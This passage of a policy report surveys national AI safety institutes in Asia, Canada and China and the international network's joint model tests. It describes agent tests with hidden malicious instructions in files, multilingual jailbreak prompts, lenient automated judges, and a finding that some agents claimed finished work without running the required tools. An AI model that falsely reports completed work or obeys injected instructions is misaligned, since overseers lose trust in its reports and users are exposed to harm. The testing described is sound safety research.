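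Singapore and Britain led a joint exercise of this kind, and Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Telugu has more than 80 million speakers, nearly all of them in India, which does not belong to the Network.

In the first half of 2026, Singapore and South Korea tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) describes the results. Agents sometimes looked up or passed on information they should have kept private, even though no one was attacking them. Agents that did their tasks well were not always careful with data, and some claimed to have finished work when they had not run the tools it required. These results are a valuable warning to any office planning to use agents, but the report calls the models A, B and C, so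 a buyer cannot use it to choose between products.

Singapore also presents itself as able to bring rival blocs together. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator had testers from nine Asian countries, including China and India, look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. In April 2025 Singapore hosted researchers from American companies and Chinese universities, among others, who agreed on the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once in use.

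Singapore is a credible host because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing and no frontier developer to protect. But the Singapore Consensus binds no government and mostly concerns research that both sides want anyway. Getting American and Chinese institutes to share unpublished test results would be a much harder test of Singapore's influence.

### South Korea's ambition and its six evaluators

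When South Korea opened its institute, the government said it wanted the institute to become a hub for the Asia-Pacific region. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, still has a version of this ambition. In June he told 이 that he wanted to lead a Korean style of evaluation that would be accepted internationally. In November he said the goal was for other countries to recognise safety results obtained in South Korea, according to *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). Such recognition would spare companies from repeating similar tests in every country.

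This idea of a hub is more modest than Britain's in 2023 and probably more achievable, because mutual recognition requires only that institutes agree on methods and trust each other's work. The first steps have been small. 日本時事新聞's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026) reports that the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October, with 30 participants.

The institute has far fewer resources than its ambitions require. Six of the seven people in its evaluation office do technical testing, and the other works on law and norms. The testers have five servers with AI chips, two of them rented. Lee's office considers this too little to properly test the largest models or models without safeguards.

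Even so, the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. If the same six people had done nothing else for those 16 months, they would have had just over two person-months per model. That is enough for automated tests and some probing by hand, but probably not for the long simulated attacks that AISI runs, which require repeated attempts and a lot of computing power.

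Outsiders cannot judge the quality of this work, because in May the institute published only the models' names and the kinds of test. 이 reports that people in the industry suspect the institute was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models lagged behind foreign ones. The suspicion is plausible, because the institute also evaluates models in the science ministry's programme to develop Korean AI, and its parent body comes under the same ministry. Kim has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refuses, which still allows companies to block unfavourable results.

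South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis but little power. The act directs the science minister to provide for an institute that studies AI risks, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains, and the government had opened one shortly before parliament passed the law. Officials called the act's safety duties for the most capable models a world first, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, although similar EU duties had applied since August 2025.

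Companies can be fined for refusing government inspections or defying corrective orders, but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the ministry has promised a one-year grace period. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), which is negligible for a leading developer. Kim stressed that his institute does not approve or stop releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government make those decisions.

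Kim said the main unsolved problem was getting access to models before release. The institute or the ministry had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic between April and June, but these cover shared methods, Korean-language tests and information about cyber threats, all of which a company can provide without handing over an unreleased model. Five months later, Kim said companies do not let the institute test their models just because it wants to. He wants to secure access through better testing skills, diplomacy and law.

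Two proposals would change the institute's legal position. Lee wants to amend the act to make the institute independent, with control of its own budget and staff. The American think tank ITIF, in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), proposes authorising the institute to test systems already in use in sensitive sectors, track their failures and publish its findings. ITIF's idea suits South Korea better, since the country has much more authority over a hospital or bank that uses AI in Seoul than over a laboratory in San Francisco. But the institute would also need the independence Lee proposes if it were to publish embarrassing results about Korean products.

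The government's spending suggests different priorities. Its plans for 2027 include over 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion for safety and trust, less than 0.5% as much, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The larger sum reflects a fear of losing access to foreign AI. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) links this fear to the country's push to control the systems that defend its infrastructure. A new state-backed project will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips to train a frontier model, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). If the project succeeds, the institute will finally have a frontier developer subject to Korean law, but the government that oversees the institute will also partly own the developer.

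### India's institute without a laboratory

The Indian government announced its institute in January 2025 with a hub-and-spoke design. The hub is the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to develop AI. It invites proposals on chosen themes, and the spokes, which are universities and their partners, build the tools. India therefore has no equivalent of AISI's central testing team.

The mission's safety programme focuses on local harms. Its projects include work on reducing bias in healthcare systems, detecting deepfakes, removing unwanted knowledge from trained models and auditing algorithms. In November 2025 the government's AI guidelines called for a way of assessing risks based on evidence of harm in India, and for a national database of AI incidents. They recommended relying on existing laws for now.

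There is a good case for this focus. India has more than a billion people, 22 languages listed in its constitution, and forms of discrimination, such as caste, that a test written in California might leave out. Researchers can study many of these harms using public products and local data, without access to unreleased models. The design is also cheap because universities already employ the researchers. The safety programme receives 205 million rupees (roughly $2.5 million), about 0.2 per cent of the mission's original budget and an even smaller share than South Korea gives to safety.

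The weaknesses appear when work is urgent or secret. A company with a dangerous new model will want to deal with one secure team, which a dozen university groups on separate grants would struggle to provide. A professor with a two-year project also cannot easily set it aside to test a model released last week. A small permanent team at the hub would solve much of the problem while leaving the research on local harms where it is.

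### What governments hope to gain

Of the reasons governments give for these institutes, the need to test local languages and risks has the best support. Kim says the same model can get different safety results in English and in Korean, so a foreign test result does not settle whether a product is safe for Korean users. The joint tests and India's projects address problems that the largest institutes have less reason to study. Data on how often companies fixed a model after such a test would strengthen the case, but the institutes seldom report it.

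Joining international talks is a weaker reason to build a laboratory. Kenya joined the Network without one, and India is not a member even though it has an institute. Canada and Australia jointly led the Network's research on AI-generated content and published its agenda in July 2025, four months before Australia announced an institute. India hosted the global AI summit in February 2026 more because of its size and diplomacy than its testing. Technical staff probably do help a country contribute usefully once it has joined the talks, as Singapore's role in the language tests suggests.

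South Korea's institute benefits domestic companies. It assessed AI systems for the internet company Kakao and for the National Assembly before the systems went into use. It has also asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could run risky tests. Canada has an agreement with Cohere, its best-known developer of language models. Smaller companies that could not afford their own tests gain the most from such help. But an institute that exists partly to help national companies has a conflict of interest, since it has a reason to be lenient with them.

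Advice to regulators has produced fewer visible results. Australia's government asked its institute to advise regulators, and South Korea's system depends on the ministry using its institute's evidence. But there is little public record so far of a regulator in any of the seven countries restricting a product because of an institute's test. This may change as South Korea's grace period ends.

Canadian officials made a broader economic argument in 2024. François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, said the institute would build trust, leading more people to adopt AI and so raising productivity, according to The Logic. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) quotes the head of a Canadian AI institute who expected the programme to attract worldwide investment. These claims are hard to test. Research grants and a guide for evaluators have probably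 reached few of the people deciding whether to use AI at work.

### Duplication and the case for specialising

Critics say that small institutes repeat work that larger ones do better. CSIS did find overlap when it compared the Network's members in 2024, with most planning to work on the same seven functions, including research, testing and guidelines. Staff shortages make the problem worse, because an institute with six evaluators cannot cover all of hacking, biology, agents and manipulation.

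As a rough example, suppose a full evaluation of a model takes ten weeks of work on general abilities and two on local languages and risks. Seven institutes working separately would spend 84 weeks on each model. If one institute did the general part for all seven and each did its own local part, the total would be 24 weeks. Having a second institute repeat the general part as a check would bring it to 34. Some duplication is worthwhile because evaluators make mistakes and a government may distrust another's results, but all seven institutes don't need to do the general part.

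Defenders reply that institutes should specialise, and that lack of access is a reason to do so. Anyone with a subscription can test whether a chatbot's safeguards fail in Thai, but measuring its hacking ability requires fuller access, which few institutes will get. However, tests of public products find flaws only after people have started using them. A small institute can examine open-weight models as thoroughly as AISI can if it has enough computing power, though South Korea's five servers show that this is a serious constraint.

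Published proposals differ on how to divide work among the institutes. A CSIS paper, partly funded by Microsoft, recommended dividing it by comparative advantage. The United States, Britain and Singapore would do more of the work at first, while countries such as Kenya and Australia would make specialised contributions. Members would have a say in proportion to the money, staff and expertise they provided. CSIS expected this to favour American and British leadership.

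This would be efficient, but the countries with the least money would have the least influence over what everyone tests, even though they may face risks that the leaders haven't noticed. Kore and Dhawan warn in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that without money and technical capacity, institutes in poorer countries could become token members. It would be fairer to give each institute the lead on its speciality, whatever its budget, so that a country contributing native speakers and local knowledge could set the agenda for the tests that need them.

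Kim also proposes dividing the work within South Korea. He wants private specialists to do much of the testing, with the institute helping them reach an international standard, because testing whether AI helps someone make a dangerous chemical takes different skills from testing whether it encourages addiction in teenagers. This arrangement would let a small budget cover more testing, but it brings back the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they test.

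Any division of labour also depends on the institutes with access sharing what they learn. Canada is well placed to receive this information. In October it renewed its partnership with Britain, and the two governments agreed to improve information sharing, including by using Five Eyes intelligence alliance channels for sensitive reports. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) adds that they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. South Korea, Singapore, India and Kenya are outside the alliance and may receive only the results that others are willing to publish, even if they specialise just as sensibly.

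### Countries with no institute

The Network includes 35 of the United Nations' 193 member states, counting all 27 EU states. Kenya is the only African country among them. Some of the 158 states outside the Network have institutes or plans for them. Kore and Dhawan mention India, Brazil and Israel, and say that Brazil announced an institute focused on environmental uses of AI. But most of the 158 have neither an institute nor plans for one.

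Countries that do not lead in AI development still face its risks. Kim pointed out that an agent carrying out someone else's task can harm people who have never used AI. He proposed procedures for sharing information about such incidents across borders, including logs of the agent's instructions and actions.

Building a full institute would be a poor use of money for many of these governments. They can run free tools such as Inspect and Moonshot on the systems they plan to buy, and buy only from suppliers that cooperate with testing. They can also collect reports of harm. South Korea plans to open a public portal for this, possibly in early 2027. It has also recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and risks, and its institute checks their reports and passes them on to the companies. A country with no AI laboratory could copy much of this scheme, although the companies would have less reason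 to respond to its reports.

Neighbouring countries could share an institute, as EU members partly do through the AI Office. A regional team could cover several related languages, and companies would find it harder to ignore than a single small government. The countries would have to agree on where to host it, how to keep it funded and whose risks to test first, and governments have found such questions hard to settle in the past.

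CSIS wanted the Network to admit more countries but suggested requiring a minimum of expertise, because members with little to contribute would slow the group down. It suggested partnerships with the others through organisations such as the OECD and the G20. This requirement would keep meetings productive but exclude the countries that most need help to build expertise. Admitting some countries as associate members, with training and early access to results but no duty to run tests, would address much of the concern about speed. Canada's government has been promoting an international board to evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Its AI minister discussed the board in September with the G7, a group of rich countries that are all already in the Network or the EU. He had talked about AI safety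 with other G20 countries a few days earlier.

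## China's AI safety bodies

China does not belong to the Network, although its developers make many of the best open-weight models and its government has more legal power over AI companies than most members' governments do. Its counterpart to the AI safety institutes is a coalition of existing organisations that represents the country abroad. Regulators hold the legal power and have used it mainly to control the content AI services provide to the public.

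### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented it as equivalent to other countries' institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. The association did not test models itself, though some of its members did.

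| Member | What it is | Work on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Leading technical university | Policy advice and international dialogues |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | Evaluates models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research laboratory | Evaluates models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research body under the industry ministry | Evaluates models |
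| China Center for Information Industry Development | Research body under the industry ministry | Little, since it mostly supports industry associations |

During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing between them. Tsinghua University is at the centre of the coalition, which uses the university's address and telephone number. The coalition's leading figures include people who have warned about AI for years, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing.

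Fu wrote that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry gave it. They found no separate staff, research team or budget, and the website was only in English. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) described much the same situation. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest this reflects what each audience wants to hear.

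The association has published little. Its founding statement proposes that the United Nations be the central forum for AI governance, with the institutes exchanging methods and discussing common risks. It also calls for early warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human survival, and for the international community to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. This last aim is hard to reconcile with Fu's defense of open-source models in her article announcing the association. She conceded that they might be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find.

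Since then, CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, it hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. More than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, attended a workshop at the conference, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that China's proposed world AI organisation will replace CnAISDA as the country's main body for international engagement.

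CnAISDA has no staff to reassign when a dangerous model appears, as a single government laboratory would, and its members set their own priorities. But those members give China more testing capacity than CnAISDA's lack of staff suggests. CAICT tests for risks ranging from content that the government thinks harms China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of Chinese evaluations sometimes unclear. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT again invited companies to register for its safety assessments in 2026.

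Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests by a major state-affiliated think tank, which found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's own tests showed in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to *AI Safety in China*. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold.

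### Rules before public release

China's main binding rules for chatbots and similar services date from 2023. A company that wants to offer the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and can suspend the service if it breaks the rules. The British government lacks these powers to demand information and stop a release.

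A 2024 technical standard sets out how the assessment works. It lists 31 risks, which cover content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of others' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 questions about these risks and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit stops companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

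Singer and colleagues conclude that the assessments focus mainly on politically sensitive content. The test grades a model's answers and doesn't measure what a determined attacker could do with the model if its safeguards were removed. A score of 90 per cent would be poor protection against the worst misuse, where one harmful answer may be enough. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally, a gap that worries British MPs too.

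The system could still become a check on dangerous capabilities. Hogue-Spears argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would need to add little to control a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. This is probably right about the law, since regulators could add tests of hacking and biology to an assessment that companies already have to pass. But someone would have to develop and run those tests. The rules were also written for online services such as chatbots, which a regulator can switch off, and it cannot do the same to a model that people abroad have already downloaded.

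Chinese officials have been paying more attention to the dangers of AI. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the 2025 version kept the Party's focus on information content but also responded to the spread of open-source models. According to Concordia AI, a third version followed in September 2026, and China's AI regulator warned that month about loss of control and biological risks. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 has also proposed eight standards for AI agents.

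These documents are mostly voluntary, like the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed through an industry alliance. The rule against AI partners for minors, however, is binding. China has therefore regulated content and consumer protection firmly, but it relies on voluntary measures, much as Britain does, for the extreme risks that AISI studies.

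Open-weight releases remain the hardest case. Concordia AI wrote in October 2026 that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end them. Some developers have become more cautious on their own. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot limited the use of its Kimi models for hacking.

### Why China is outside the Network

Neither China nor the Network's members seem to have published an official reason for China's absence. Timing offers a partial explanation. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the Network did not include China when it began, and China had no national institute at that time. But Kenya had no institute either and still became a member.

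According to Singer and colleagues, American policymakers also fear that technical cooperation could help China improve capabilities with military uses, and some legislators want to restrict joint research. The US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. CAISI's duties include looking for flaws and foreign influence in "adversary" systems, so having Chinese institutions as partners in the same network would be awkward.

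Another objection is that China means something different by safety. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders' calls for "safe" and "controllable" AI had long seemed to refer to national security and state control of the technology. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the official view "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. This difference is a good reason not to adopt China's tests of political content, but a weaker reason to avoid comparing tests for chemical weapons or hacking, where the two sides are trying to prevent much the same thing.

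China has traditionally preferred to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and many developing countries share its objections to American rules. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, said in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US", and that global governance could not become a closed club. She was discussing bilateral talks, but her objections apply even more to a network that the United States helped to found. American controls on chip exports have added to the mistrust. A participant in the Biden administration's efforts recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave American proposals for safety talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of those controls.

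### Talks with the United States

The Chinese and American governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, and later that year agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, Xi Jinping told Trump in 2025 that their countries could cooperate on AI, but the American side did not mention it afterwards.

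Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. In September he proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls, which probably made agreement easier. The first exchange took place within the countries' trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

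During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with another round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They did not agree to slow development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that China's foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and that Trump also opposed one.

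On 11 November Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the United States and China had begun a new round of dialogue and were building the channel. Six days later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the November talks as due, and reported that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By early December neither government seemed to have announced that the talks had taken place.

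The channel could still be valuable. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned in May that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could use the channel to explain. But China would have little reason to believe it without logs or other technical evidence, and preparing that evidence is closer to the work of a testing institute than to that of the treasury and trade officials who have led the talks.

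### Britain and the scientists

Britain has been more willing than the United States to involve China. It invited China to the Bletchley summit despite controversy at home, and AISI has since approached Chinese organisations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-directs a China-UK research centre on AI ethics and governance. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists him among the leaders of a Chinese safety programme. China also has a nominee on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to Bengio (2026).

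Scientists have often gone further than their governments. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have signed statements warning that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Think tanks and universities run a wider set of unofficial talks, which *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes as an informal network. None of these talks can commit a government, but they do spread ideas. The commitments that the 17 Chinese companies signed were a domestic version of the ones developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

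### Cooperation with China or without it

The main argument for including China in the Network is that Chinese models are already widely used. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so testing has to happen first, and testing a Chinese model at that stage requires the cooperation of its developer or the Chinese government. The Network is therefore least able to arrange early testing for Chinese open-weight models, which are among the models that need it most.

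The argument for excluding China is that allies can share more without it. Institutes hold working attacks on safeguards and details of dangerous biology, which a rival state could use. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow talks backed by tighter export controls. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) see more benefit in talking, because Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses. China could learn the same about the United States.

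The case for limiting membership to like-minded countries is strong when secrets are involved, but the Network handles few of them. Britain and Canada plan to use intelligence channels for their most sensitive reports, and in September the White House kept new models even from AISI. The Network's first joint guidance covers ordinary automated tests and is publicly available, including in China, so excluding China from that kind of work protects very little.

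Parallel tests of open-weight models would be a sensible starting point. Chinese and foreign evaluators could run the same public questions on the same model and compare scores, without exchanging secrets or needing anyone's permission to use the model. Singapore has already worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, according to Singer and colleagues. The Entity List would make it harder for American evaluators to work with BAAI, but CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory could take its place.

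CnAISDA cannot give orders to Chinese companies, so its membership of the Network would not by itself prevent the release of a dangerous model. Chinese regulators do have that power, and foreign institutes would achieve more by persuading them to test models for hacking and biological misuse, including open-weight models before their weights are published. Chinese officials have their own reasons to agree, since criminals could use a dangerous model against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as against foreign ones.

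## The international network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has published three joint tests and a guide to good practice, but it has no power over companies or over its own ten members.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began with the Seoul Statement, which governments issued at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Germany and Italy signed it, but according to CSIS, the American government left them off the list of founding members that September and added Kenya. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that the two countries take part only through the European Union. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and membership has not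 changed since.

They launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, at a meeting that also allocated more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, as Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reported. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets four priorities:

1. Research: study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
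2. Testing: work towards common best practices, possibly through joint tests and by sharing results from members' own evaluations.
3. Guidance: develop shared approaches, for example to interpreting tests.
4. Inclusion: share information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

Each of the four contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members decide for themselves how much to do. An institute that finds something alarming in a model has no duty to tell the others. The members created no common inspectorate and gave no institute the right to test a model that another has received.

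Most of the institutes could hardly have promised more, because they depend on access that developers grant voluntarily and could not guarantee it to anyone else. Even the EU's legal powers over developers were almost two years away.

### One model, three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, before the launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages. The mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably already too easy for strong models, but the institutes mainly wanted to see whether their results would match.

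The institutes' results on the mathematics test did not match at first. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's score was more than six points below the American one. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different methods of extracting the final answer from the model's text. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to almost exactly the American figure.

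| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading score | Method in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The reading test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. Its score, F1, combines precision (roughly, how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (roughly, how much of the correct answer it includes). The American score was more than nine points above the British one, this time because the American team had spent longer tuning its instructions to get the best performance from the model, rather than because of an error. A minister who saw only one of these scores could not have known how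 much of it was due to the tester.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* concludes that small differences in testing method can have a large effect on test results. This is probably the Network's most useful finding. The work took about two months and used a model that anyone could download.

Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

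### Ten languages and an automated judge

The second test, published in February 2025, measured whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. An early account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), lists only Singapore as leader. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Australia and Japan also ran them in one language each.

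The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Members produced more than 6,000 translations. A third model judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and people who knew the language then judged the same answers.

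Human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

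The automated judge's ratings differed from those of human evaluators on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human evaluator did not.

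Translation caused other problems. The Canadian team judged Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. A prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in *The Waste Land* therefore no longer described an offence, which shows that the same prompt can test different things at different institutes.

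The results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few human evaluators. Vij and colleagues also did not disclose which model got which score. This probably made the exercise easier to publish, but it prevents a government from using the results to choose between the two models.

### Testing agents

The third test, in July 2025, was the largest. It covered AI agents and had two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking. Every member except the United States participated.

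For the first part, Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools the agents used were simulated, so nothing they did had real consequences. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
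- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden malicious instruction. The agent should ignore it.
- The user asks for something harmless that carries a hidden risk, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask the user first.

The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These rates are far below those in the second test, but they do not measure safety alone. In the third kind of task, an agent failed if it leaked something, refused the task or could not work its tools. Agents often failed at harmless tasks, about 30 per cent of the time in English, so some of the low scores reflect incompetence.

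The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, before counting mistakes in translation or judgement. Results were slightly better in English than in other languages overall, but this pattern did not hold for both models.

Two models used as judges disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks on average. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than people. An institute that relied on them could easily report a judge's error as a difference between two agents.

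France tried a different model and different instructions for the judges. South Korea varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found that changing it made no significant difference to safety. South Korea also found that larger models were generally safer, with one exception in the fraud tasks. Singapore and South Korea followed up this exercise with a study of data leaks, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

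In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two other models on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks. They usually gave the agent ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens added almost no successes.

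However, the scores could depend heavily on how testers counted successes. On the easier benchmark, the two models solved 49 and 57 per cent of the tasks in only some attempts. A tester who counted a task as solved after one success in ten attempts would therefore report a much higher score than one who averaged the attempts. Faults in the test computers also affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed.

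Temperature affected one of the two models, but the published accounts differ on which. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt Model E, while UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, names Model F. One account presumably has the labels mixed up, but outsiders cannot rerun the test to check because the models are anonymous.

### Who ran the models

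The three joint tests involved every member in some way, but a few institutes did most of the technical work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviews the published record of each institute's role. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three tests.

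Kenya's contribution grew between the second and third tests. In the second, it judged and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran and scored them. The automated judges were least reliable in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi, and the Network has no Indian institute to help with the last two.

This division of labour may have been sensible, since running every test in one place removes many accidental differences. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models, though Canada's position suggests that money was not the only reason they did not. But an institute that only translates and judges answers does not learn to run tests and has to trust the institute that does. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one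 part of the work. That would be slower, but it would do more for inclusion, the Network's fourth priority, than another round of translation.

### The change of name

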